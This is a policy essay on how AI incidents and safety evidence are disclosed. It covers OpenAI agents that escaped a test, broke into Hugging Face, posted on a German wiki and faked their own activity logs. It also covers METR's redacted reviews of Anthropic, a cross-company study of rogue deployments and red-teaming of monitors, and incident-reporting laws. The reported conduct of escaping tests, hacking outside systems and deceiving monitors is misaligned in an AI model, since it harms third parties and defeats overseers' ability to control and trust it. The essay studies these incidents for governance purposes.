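On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed another incident, having found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German website for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the incident publicly, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Five days after the acknowledgement, OpenAI sent the Australian government its late notice about the health statistics website.

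OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in within a day of discovering it, but by then Hugging Face had already told the public and the police. In the wiki case, nobody outside OpenAI had noticed, and the company stayed silent. Security concerns do little to justify that silence, since an attacker would have learned almost nothing from a short notice that agents had been posting on an outside website.

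The wiki researchers also needed no invitation, because they rebuilt deleted pages from the site's public edit history. OpenAI therefore could not control what they asked or wrote. But the researchers could not see the agents' reasoning, which only OpenAI could supply.

OpenAI said in September that it was "past time" for standards on reporting such behaviour. It promised that within weeks it would publish a voluntary framework covering incidents in training, testing and public use. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure has limits and that US transparency laws should cover these events.

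The deadlines in OpenAI's August report are for its own staff. Its monitoring system should alert them within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also promised to settle who decides when to notify affected companies, but set no deadline for notifying them.

A deadline for telling outsiders would raise the same question as the deadline in the SAFE draft, which is when the clock starts. If SAFE's four business days had started on 20 July, when OpenAI realised its models were involved, the deadline would have changed nothing, because OpenAI went public the next day. If they had started with the alert of 27 June, OpenAI would have had to report by 2 July, nine days before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. That report would have described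 agents misusing a package server inside OpenAI, with no outside victim yet, so a rule that covers only completed break-ins would not have required it.

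## METR's outside reviews: when redacted evidence would help rival developers

OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited what METR's investigators could quote about the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic removed much more from a report that METR published on 5 November 2026, mainly because the evidence could help other companies build powerful AI sooner.

The report estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Nothing had failed, so it isn't strictly a failure analysis, but it contains a lot of what the first section called research knowledge. Reviewers need that knowledge to judge risk, because very fast progress could produce dangerous abilities before anyone is ready for them.

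### What METR saw and what readers can check

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 people. Their list of what they saw, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient training had become, computing budgets, staff surveys and documents on research AI did by itself. The list is a summary because Anthropic redacted the detailed version. In a few cases, Anthropic considered information too sensitive to show METR at all.

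METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's aim, as quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some of the cuts hard to describe without revealing the redacted material.

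| Question | METR's published answer | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Are Anthropic's models improving faster? | Yes, at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times | Scores for released models, but the case relies on unreleased ones |
| Is faster growth in computing power the cause? | No, and METR is confident of this | Very little, because Anthropic treats its computing figures as commercially sensitive |
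| Is help from AI the cause? | Probably most of it | Staff surveys, which METR considers very weak evidence |
| Will anything slow progress in the next year? | METR saw no major obstacle but isn't confident | Almost nothing, because Anthropic removed the analysis |

The best public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic earlier published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at public models could argue that there was one jump and otherwise no change of pace.

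The staff surveys can't settle the matter. Employees using the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave the figure little weight because employees had answered quickly and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

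METR concedes that the report falls short of "evidence transparency", the term Cotra (2026) uses in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible so that readers can form their own view. Cotra, one of METR's Hugging Face investigators, wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The shortfall is particularly harmful here because other scientists could have helped interpret the hidden evidence. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it together.

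The public evidence had also misled well-informed people. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Thezvi thinks they should have known better, since the companies had been saying for months that progress was speeding up. But outsiders have good reason to discount what a company says about its own progress, so an independent check is useful.

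### Commercial secrecy and safety secrecy

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the exact reasons Anthropic's AI development is speeding up are commercially sensitive. Publishing them could also give others "a roadmap" for going faster, McCandlish said, which would worsen the risks that concern METR.

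Outsiders can hardly tell these two reasons apart. Suppose a rival is still improving its models at the old rate, and the redacted evidence would let it improve them 1.5 times as fast. Over a year, publication would give the rival an extra six months of progress at the old rate. Both someone worried about safety and an Anthropic shareholder would then have a reason to favor the redaction, the first because faster progress adds danger and the second because Anthropic would lose some of its lead.

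The safety argument is strongest if the rivals are less careful than Anthropic, which is the situation that worries Wasil and colleagues, and weaker if they are just as careful. It is also in tension with Anthropic's own conduct, because the company is still following the roadmap it considers dangerous to share. Anthropic could reply that its chief executive has called for the whole industry to slow down, and that sharing the method would make a slowdown harder.

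The redactions can't remove the whole hazard. The published conclusion is that AI has probably helped to double the pace of progress and that no major obstacle is in sight. This is what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, since any rival could infer from it that using AI for research is worth the money. The large developers presumably knew this already, so the redactions mostly protect the method.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, its public account of the catastrophic risks from its models, has an omission that the roadmap argument doesn't cover. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and judged it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated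 1.97 from one of the private indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

Learning that a figure is 1.97, rather than just "less than 2", wouldn't help a rival build anything. The difference matters much more to regulators and investors. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. In Anthropic's defence, its public sentence was consistent with its central estimate, and it let METR publish the discrepancy in the same month it planned to sell shares to the public. Still, the possibility of helping rivals is a poor reason to leave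 out a number that describes the risk without explaining how to reproduce the progress.

### Reviewing four rivals at once

METR had already tried out a procedure for handling several companies' secrets together. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start small ones but couldn't make them highly robust against the companies' defences. The pilot went as follows:

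1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored AI.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which non-public facts METR could publish. It could have a fact removed, or included without the company's name. Until it approved something, it could also withdraw without the public finding out.
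4. METR wrote one public report on the industry. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication, but they had no right to approve or block it.
5. METR published the report with a redaction summary statement, which tells readers whether any removed material was important to the conclusions.

The private reports let METR discuss a company's weaknesses frankly without revealing them to its competitors. Removing names from the public report gives only limited protection, because each of the four companies can recognise the facts about itself and has only three others to consider for the rest. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This presumably made them more willing to take part, but it leaves customers unable to tell which company is safest.

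Companies could withdraw without readers knowing. If the company with the most alarming findings did so, the industry would look safer than it is. METR offered this option to preserve its relationships with the companies, and may have needed it to get four competitors to join a process with no precedent. In later rounds, METR could publish the list of participants at the start, so that readers could see if one withdrew.

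### What a redaction summary statement guarantees

For the pilot, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. This is limited reassurance, because METR noted a redaction only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgment. The companies also had some interesting supporting details removed, which METR didn't mention individually.

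A detail can be unimportant to METR's conclusion and still be what another developer needs. Suppose a company's monitoring missed one kind of misbehaviour, and METR already had plenty of other evidence that the monitoring was imperfect. Redacting the example would not change METR's conclusion, so METR's statement about the redactions would report no problem. But another developer whose monitoring had the same gap would not learn about it from the review.

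The assurances have also varied between reviews. After METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato, a METR staff member, listed the redacted items, which included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none affected the conclusions or tone. METR (2025) went further when it reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models, judging that Anthropic's publicly stated reasons justified the redactions on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. This kind of assurance is the most useful because it covers the reasons for the redactions as well as their effect.

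A company can avoid scrutiny of its redactions by leaving evidence out of its report from the start, since there is then nothing to redact. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, reports no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on. But the risk report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public couldn't see, and METR did not review whether leaving them out was appropriate.

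### Keeping the companies' secrets apart

A reviewer that works with several competitors could leak one company's research to another in a careless conversation. METR sorts its information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed. The strictest level covers facts about unreleased models, including what they can do, who made them and when METR will test them. Only the researchers directly involved have access, and they refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". More of METR's staff can see its own methods and test tasks, and METR eventually publishes much of this work.

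The levels appear as labels on documents and chat channels, so staff don't have to remember them. METR also trains new employees with mock questioning and keeps a log of slips and near misses. Its list of easy mistakes includes naming a company in a calendar entry that appears on a meeting-room display, and betting on a public prediction market about something seen in confidence. Another is telling people that METR *doesn't* have access to a model, because after a few such denials a listener can work out which one it does have.

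These precautions also reduce what a thief could get from any one account. But METR as a whole is still an attractive target, as a shared incident archive would be. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models and run up a large bill. In May attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. It counted both as near misses and spent more on security.

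Separating the projects also has a drawback for safety. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, includes two exercises in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They found new weaknesses at both companies. METR is one of the few organisations that could notice a weakness the two share, but only if someone is allowed to compare the two sets of findings.

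### When the hidden evidence is more worrying

In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR assessed Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right as of July 2026, mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

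The same report also has a section on misalignment, the danger that AI models act against their developer's intentions, which METR reviewed separately in October 2026. Evidence on that danger can include examples of monitoring that missed a model's misbehaviour, and the reason for keeping them secret has to be different. They would teach a rival little about building a stronger model, though they could help an attacker, or embarrass the company. They would be far more useful to other developers than the evidence on research speed:

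| Material | Value for repairs elsewhere | Value to a rival's research | Value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is speeding up Anthropic's research | Low | High | Low |
| Examples of weak monitoring | High | Low | High until repaired |

Redacting the causes of the speed-up therefore prevents few repairs at other developers. It mainly hurts people trying to judge the risk or set rules for the industry. Redacting examples of weak monitoring is harder to defend, because it can keep other developers from fixing similar weaknesses. A company might reply that it can warn the others privately, and the Frontier Model Forum's agreement allows members to use shared information to improve monitoring. But Cotra writes that companies have tried sharing evidence privately and that it is very difficult in practice. In Cotra's experience, researchers at AI companies learn about each other's safety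 work mainly from public documents, which are usually too vague to be as helpful as they could be.

This also partly supports Anthropic's worry, since a rival's researchers who read public reports for safety methods can read them for training methods too. Anthropic could address both concerns by permanently removing the training details and releasing any examples of weak monitoring once it has fixed the weaknesses.

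### How much to trust the reviewer

Readers can trust a redaction summary only as far as the reviewer is independent. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, but the companies give it access to models and free use of them, which it needs for its research. It acknowledges that its need for good relationships with them affected the pilot. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly support and that weren't very relevant to its main conclusions.

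METR's openness about this is reassuring, and so is its willingness to contradict Anthropic's public account of its own speed shortly before the largest commercial event in the company's history. A reviewer that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would have kept quiet or softened the finding. But, as with the Hugging Face report, readers can't see which criticisms METR dropped. Cotra proposes publishing more evidence so that other scientists can judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones. A redacted report gives those scientists less evidence when the company has the most to hide.

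### Which audience gets the evidence

Companies can share sensitive information without publishing it. In June 2025 METR published a preliminary proposal, *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* According to an AI-written summary on PulseAugur, the proposal suggested that companies could give such information to government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. It also acknowledged that disclosure rules could leak competitive information or discourage companies from looking for risks. The second problem would limit any redaction scheme, because reviewers can only describe evidence that has been collected.

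Anthropic now uses outside evaluators as such intermediaries. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions. Unlike the DNA study's tiers, which sort the material by hazard, Anthropic's three tiers sort the evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes them:

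| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | A narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve it |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Highest, held by METR | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to the middle tier |

Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or Anthropic's practices, and any redactions it requires must be narrowly defined. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. This is an improvement on the November assessment, which McCandlish described as separate from the new programme and which let Anthropic redact anything non-public. But the underlying dispute remains. CNA cites a person familiar with past reviews who said that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to explain a risk. METR still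 has no access to model architecture.

A government could in principle receive the full report without any rival seeing it. Thezvi supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for it. The 100-page version already exists, so Anthropic would have little extra work, and lawmakers could check whether the redactions were as necessary as the company believes. Anthropic's objection would then be that the report might leak, and the strength of that objection would depend on how well the law protects documents held by officials.

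## Incident-reporting laws and the confidentiality of what is reported

A legislature can subpoena a single report, as Piper suggested for METR's, or require developers to report incidents to the government, as California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have done. These laws also determine who may read the reports, which affects how much developers are willing to write and whether anyone else can learn from the failures.

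### What developers must report

The three state laws apply to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, with extra duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. All three define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. In the text of California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it is any of these:

- Someone gains access to a model's trained parameters, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
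- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in one incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit the behaviour.

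The first three apply only after somebody has been harmed. If a thief copied a company's best model and nobody was hurt, these laws would not require the company to report the theft.

The deadlines and recipients differ. New York's RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of having "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it has occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul signed this final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, uses the same wording. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). All three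 states also require developers to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* points out that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. It sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

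| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027, with yearly audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General | AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
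| Public-records requests | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Decided case by case |
| First public-sector summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 | No set date |

The state laws require only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. These details would be almost useless to an attacker, but they wouldn't help another developer fix much either. The final report under the EU code is far more detailed. It includes an analysis of the root cause and the inputs that led to the failure, so it could contain a working jailbreak.

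### The Hugging Face break-in under each law

When OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could have made the incident reportable in California. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

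In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined each requirement of the deception category. They couldn't tell from the public facts whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The exception for tests arguably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest requirement to meet was the increase in catastrophic risk, since the incident caused no injuries and limited financial harm, far short of mass casualties.

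Arnold and Llerena wrote this in July, and Snow testified on 10 August. On 26 August, the outside investigators reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes the case for deception much stronger. This evidence doesn't settle the question of catastrophic risk, so California's answer might not have changed. But it supports Arnold and Llerena's main complaint, that a report is supposed to prompt an investigation, yet a company has to investigate thoroughly before it can tell whether the law requires a report.

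European Commission officials said at the end of July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about break-ins by the companies' models before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This means OpenAI told the Commission within about a day of learning that its own models were responsible. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones.

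OpenAI's later decisions suggest that the boundary is unclear. In September the Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report about the agents' use of a German wiki, but declined to say when it arrived, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). A day later Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questioned whether the Act had required it. Yet OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

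### Near misses and internal testing

As with SAFE's deadlines, much depends on when the clock starts. Suppose all four laws had covered the Hugging Face incident:

| Deadline | Report due if the clock started with OpenAI's alert of 27 June | Report due if it started on 20 July, when OpenAI identified its models |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | 30 June | 23 July |
| EU code, 5 days | 2 July | 25 July |
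| California, 15 days | 12 July | 4 August |

Only the June dates could have made a difference. New York's report would have been due 11 days before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and California's one day after they did.

However, the June alert concerned a near miss, and none of the state laws requires companies to report near misses unless they meet the narrow deception test. It's also unclear how much a report would have achieved. An official reading it could not have known that Hugging Face was the next target, and the state laws give officials no power to stop a test. The main benefit would probably have been inside OpenAI, where a legal duty to explain the alert might have made senior staff look at it properly.

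The state laws do not exempt internal testing, and their reporting forms include a question about whether the incident involved internal use of a model. But a test that goes wrong usually ends before anyone is injured, so a threshold based on injury excludes most of the incidents developers could learn from. SB 53 also did not cover the break-ins that Anthropic and Meta disclosed last summer, or the wiki incident.

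The Office of Emergency Services defended the outcome, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That position is reasonable for an ordinary data breach but less convincing for an attack that a company's unreleased model carried out on another company.

OpenAI has asked California to widen its AI law to cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This would clearly include the Hugging Face incident. It would probably leave out the June alert, which concerned OpenAI's own systems, and much of the wiki activity, since posting messages on an open website exposes nothing confidential.

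### Who may read the reports

Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests in all three states, but each exemption applies only to that state's records law. Officials in all three states may send reports to other government bodies, including federal agencies. A copy held by a federal agency comes under federal records law, which has its own protection for trade secrets, but the agency would decide how to apply it.

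California and Illinois tell officials to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security before passing a report on, while New York's new office "may consider, at its discretion," the same risks. Developers therefore have a weaker assurance in New York, though a report there stays exempt from the state's records law after the office sends it to another government body.

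The tightest access rules cover reports "related to internal use of frontier models". California and Illinois must take "all necessary precautions" to restrict these to staff with "a specific need to know", while New York must take "all reasonable precautions". The rules apply mainly to the summaries that large developers file, normally every three months, on catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. These summaries are more sensitive than a short incident notice because they can reveal what an unreleased model can do. If six companies each filed four summaries a year in three states, the states would receive 72 a year in total.

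An incident report about a model already on sale doesn't clearly get the same protection. The reporting provisions also set no standard for encryption, no date for deleting old reports and no procedure for telling a developer that someone has stolen its report. At least the reports arrive through a secure portal run by California's cybersecurity centre, which is a suitable office to handle them. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the portal.

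The EU's storage rules are stricter. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary", must protect it with effective cybersecurity measures, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The data has no blanket exemption from public access, so the Commission would have to judge each request for it under its general rules on access to documents, which protect commercial interests among other things. Arnold and Llerena add that Article 78(5) lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign governments that have signed a confidentiality agreement. They want the United States to use this provision, because the AI Office may soon know things about American models that American officials don't.

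### What developers may redact

The states' redaction rules apply to documents that developers publish, such as safety frameworks and reports on new models. A developer may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe "the character and justification of the redaction", as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This description is similar to METR's redaction statements, except that the developer writes it and no outsider vouches for it.

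Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can read the unredacted documents, but the developer may insist that this happens on its own premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. Officials receive a redacted version of the auditor's report. This helps security because the most sensitive material never leaves the company, but the state has to trust the auditor's judgment about evidence its own staff may not have seen. To reduce conflicts of interest, the law bars auditors who have a financial stake in the developer and prohibits payments that depend on the audit's result.

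California would have required audits sooner if Governor Gavin Newsom had not vetoed a 2024 bill. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, believes the bill would have covered the Hugging Face incident. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the audit requirement would at least have given someone a right to ask questions.

### How lessons reach other developers

None of the three state laws names other developers among the possible recipients of an incident report. Other developers can instead expect a yearly summary with "anonymized and aggregated" information, which goes to the state's governor and legislature. No state has had to produce one yet. An incident on 2 January 2027 might not appear in a summary until January 2028 in California or New York, and January 2029 in Illinois.

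Anonymising the reports will also be difficult. With such a high threshold, a state could easily receive one report in a year, or none. A single incident can't be aggregated, and only a few companies could have caused it. Officials would have to either describe it too vaguely for anyone to learn from it or include enough detail for readers to guess the company.

New York and Illinois partly solve this problem by allowing their summaries to include any information that officials consider relevant to the safety of these models. An office could use this provision to share a lesson without linking it to an incident, for example that separate tests shouldn't share one set of credentials. New York can also write rules requiring "post-critical safety incident information" and plans for sharing. This is the most promising route in the state laws, but its value depends on how the new office uses it.

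### GovAI's recommendations

The research organisation GovAI took the Hugging Face incident as evidence that the current rules miss important failures. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, makes seven recommendations. Each would also change who holds sensitive information:

| Recommendation | Likely effect on information security |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | More reports on weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet |
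| Include training, evaluation and internal use | Reports reveal more about unreleased models |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | Outsiders see raw evidence, which can stay with the developer |
| Make it easier to identify whose agent did something | Victims know sooner whom to contact |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Each developer keeps a larger archive |
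| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | Reports become fuller, and more useful to a thief |
| Require repair plans, check them and share lessons across the industry | More recipients, who may need only the lesson |

Independent investigation would address the biggest gap. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI chose to let outsiders investigate, and it set the limits of what they could examine. GovAI notes that the EU rules don't require such an investigation either, or require developers to routinely share what they learn. Investigations could be done safely by following the approach in Illinois's audit rules, with investigators who have a legal right to see everything but work on the developer's premises.

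Safe harbours matter because none of the three state laws gives immunity to a company that reports its own failure, although California and Illinois protect employees who raise concerns. In Illinois, the Attorney General receives every incident report and is the only official who can sue for penalties, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that reports on time avoids the penalty for not reporting, but its report might show that it broke its own safety framework, which carries a separate penalty. A cautious lawyer would therefore include as little as possible in the report's "short and plain statement".

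Kolt and colleagues proposed protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. A narrower version would stop officials from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove a violation in other ways. A reckless company then couldn't escape punishment just by reporting itself first. It would be sensible to pilot this version, because nobody knows how much more candid it would make companies.

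### The Frontier Model Forum's objection

GovAI's first recommendation conflicts with the Frontier Model Forum's view that near misses should be reported mainly through voluntary channels. The Forum also argues that broad definitions would produce so many reports that officials could overlook the serious ones, and that short deadlines lead companies to report before they understand what happened.

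Its warning that voluntary sharing shouldn't trigger a duty to report is easiest to understand from New York's wording. Suppose one Forum member tells another that the second company's model has been deceiving its monitors. That message could give the recipient "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, and so start the 72-hour reporting period. A company worried about this may prefer not to receive such messages.

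New York could solve most of the problem while still covering near misses. It could base the reporting duty on the event itself, whether or not anyone shares information about it, and start the reporting period only when the company has confirmed the warning on its own systems. The rule could also set a deadline for that check to stop companies from delaying it.

The Forum's broader claim, that reporting near misses should stay voluntary, is harder to accept after last summer. OpenAI was a member of the Forum's exchange, but that was little help because OpenAI's leaders hadn't yet understood what the agents were doing.

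As a compromise on deadlines, Arnold and Llerena suggest submitting a simple notice first and a thorough account after the incident is over when a full report would interfere with fixing the problem. This answers the Forum's objection to rushed analysis. It is also safer, because the flaw is more likely to have been fixed by the time the government receives the details.

### The government as custodian

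Governments can demand information that companies would rather withhold, and the EU's AI Office has the strongest powers to do so. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, some of them about safety, security and outside evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate a model itself. American officials have had less success. Members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail", Mission Local reports, although California's Attorney General has opened an investigation.

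These powers can discourage openness. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the recent failures at AI companies as the first test of EU enforcement. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites Euronews's report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and adds that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. Both companies had informed the Commission early. The AI Office might well have investigated even if they hadn't, since the incidents were public by then, but other companies could conclude that reporting early won't earn them leniency.

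A government is also well placed to filter reports, because it doesn't compete with developers and could read a full report and send other developers only the part they need. Its staff would have to be able to tell which details are relevant to a fix and which are relevant to capabilities. Arnold and Llerena doubt that most states have the expertise, and warn that information is much less useful if it is "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". New York and Illinois will charge large developers to cover the cost of their schemes, which should help with staffing, although the offices will be competing with AI companies for the same people.

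Arnold and Llerena also criticise limits on forwarding the internal-use summaries. California and Illinois expressly allow officials to forward incident reports but don't mention the summaries, which may be more useful for national security. The limits do protect research knowledge, so a reasonable compromise would be to let the states send summaries only to one federal body with the right expertise and secure storage.

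From 2027, if an incident qualified under every law, four state offices and the AI Office would each hold a copy of the report, even before any of them shared it. If each office had an independent 5% chance of a breach in a given year, a figure made up for illustration, the chance of at least one breach would be about 23%. The state laws allow a developer to comply by following equivalent federal rules, if such rules are adopted and the state accepts them. This could reduce the number of copies, but New York would still require its own.

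Foreign companies may hesitate to share details of flaws with a developer whose government could read them, as Microsoft did with companies subject to China's reporting rule. The state laws should cause less concern because they require a company to report incidents involving its own models, not flaws that others have told it about.

Confidentiality also makes it hard to see whether the laws work. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." If the state publishes no figures, outsiders can't tell whether companies have had no reportable incidents or have failed to report them. California could publish a quarterly count of the reports it receives, even when the count is zero, without helping attackers.

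## Export licences for vulnerability information

Export controls can require developers to get a government licence before sharing information with anyone abroad. This requirement is stronger than the contract terms that limit how Frontier Model Forum members use each other's reports, because violating it can be a crime. In 2013 a group of governments extended export controls to knowledge about breaking into computers, and in 2017 they had to rewrite part of the new controls.

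### The 2013 control

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement between countries (41 in 2015) to control exports of weapons and dual-use technology. Its members agree on shared lists each December, and each country then puts them into its own law. In 2013 they added items related to "intrusion software". Roughly, this is software designed to evade a computer's monitoring or defeat its protections, and then take or alter data or make a program run an outsider's instructions.

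The Wassenaar Arrangement's members mainly wanted to stop companies from supplying spyware to repressive governments. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, describe the aim as protecting activists and dissidents. The law and policy journal Just Security cites the commercial spyware FinFisher as an intended target.

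The lists control the systems that generate, direct or deliver intrusion software, and the "technology" (technical information) for developing intrusion software, but not the software itself. Spyware companies sell these systems. The control on technology overlaps with failure analyses, because a reader can learn to write a new attack from a good explanation of how an earlier one got past a protection.

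### The American draft

In May 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, published a draft rule titled *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. It would have required a licence to export controlled items to any country except Canada. The controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". BIS would normally have refused licences for products that had or supported zero-day exploits, and could have asked applicants for source code.

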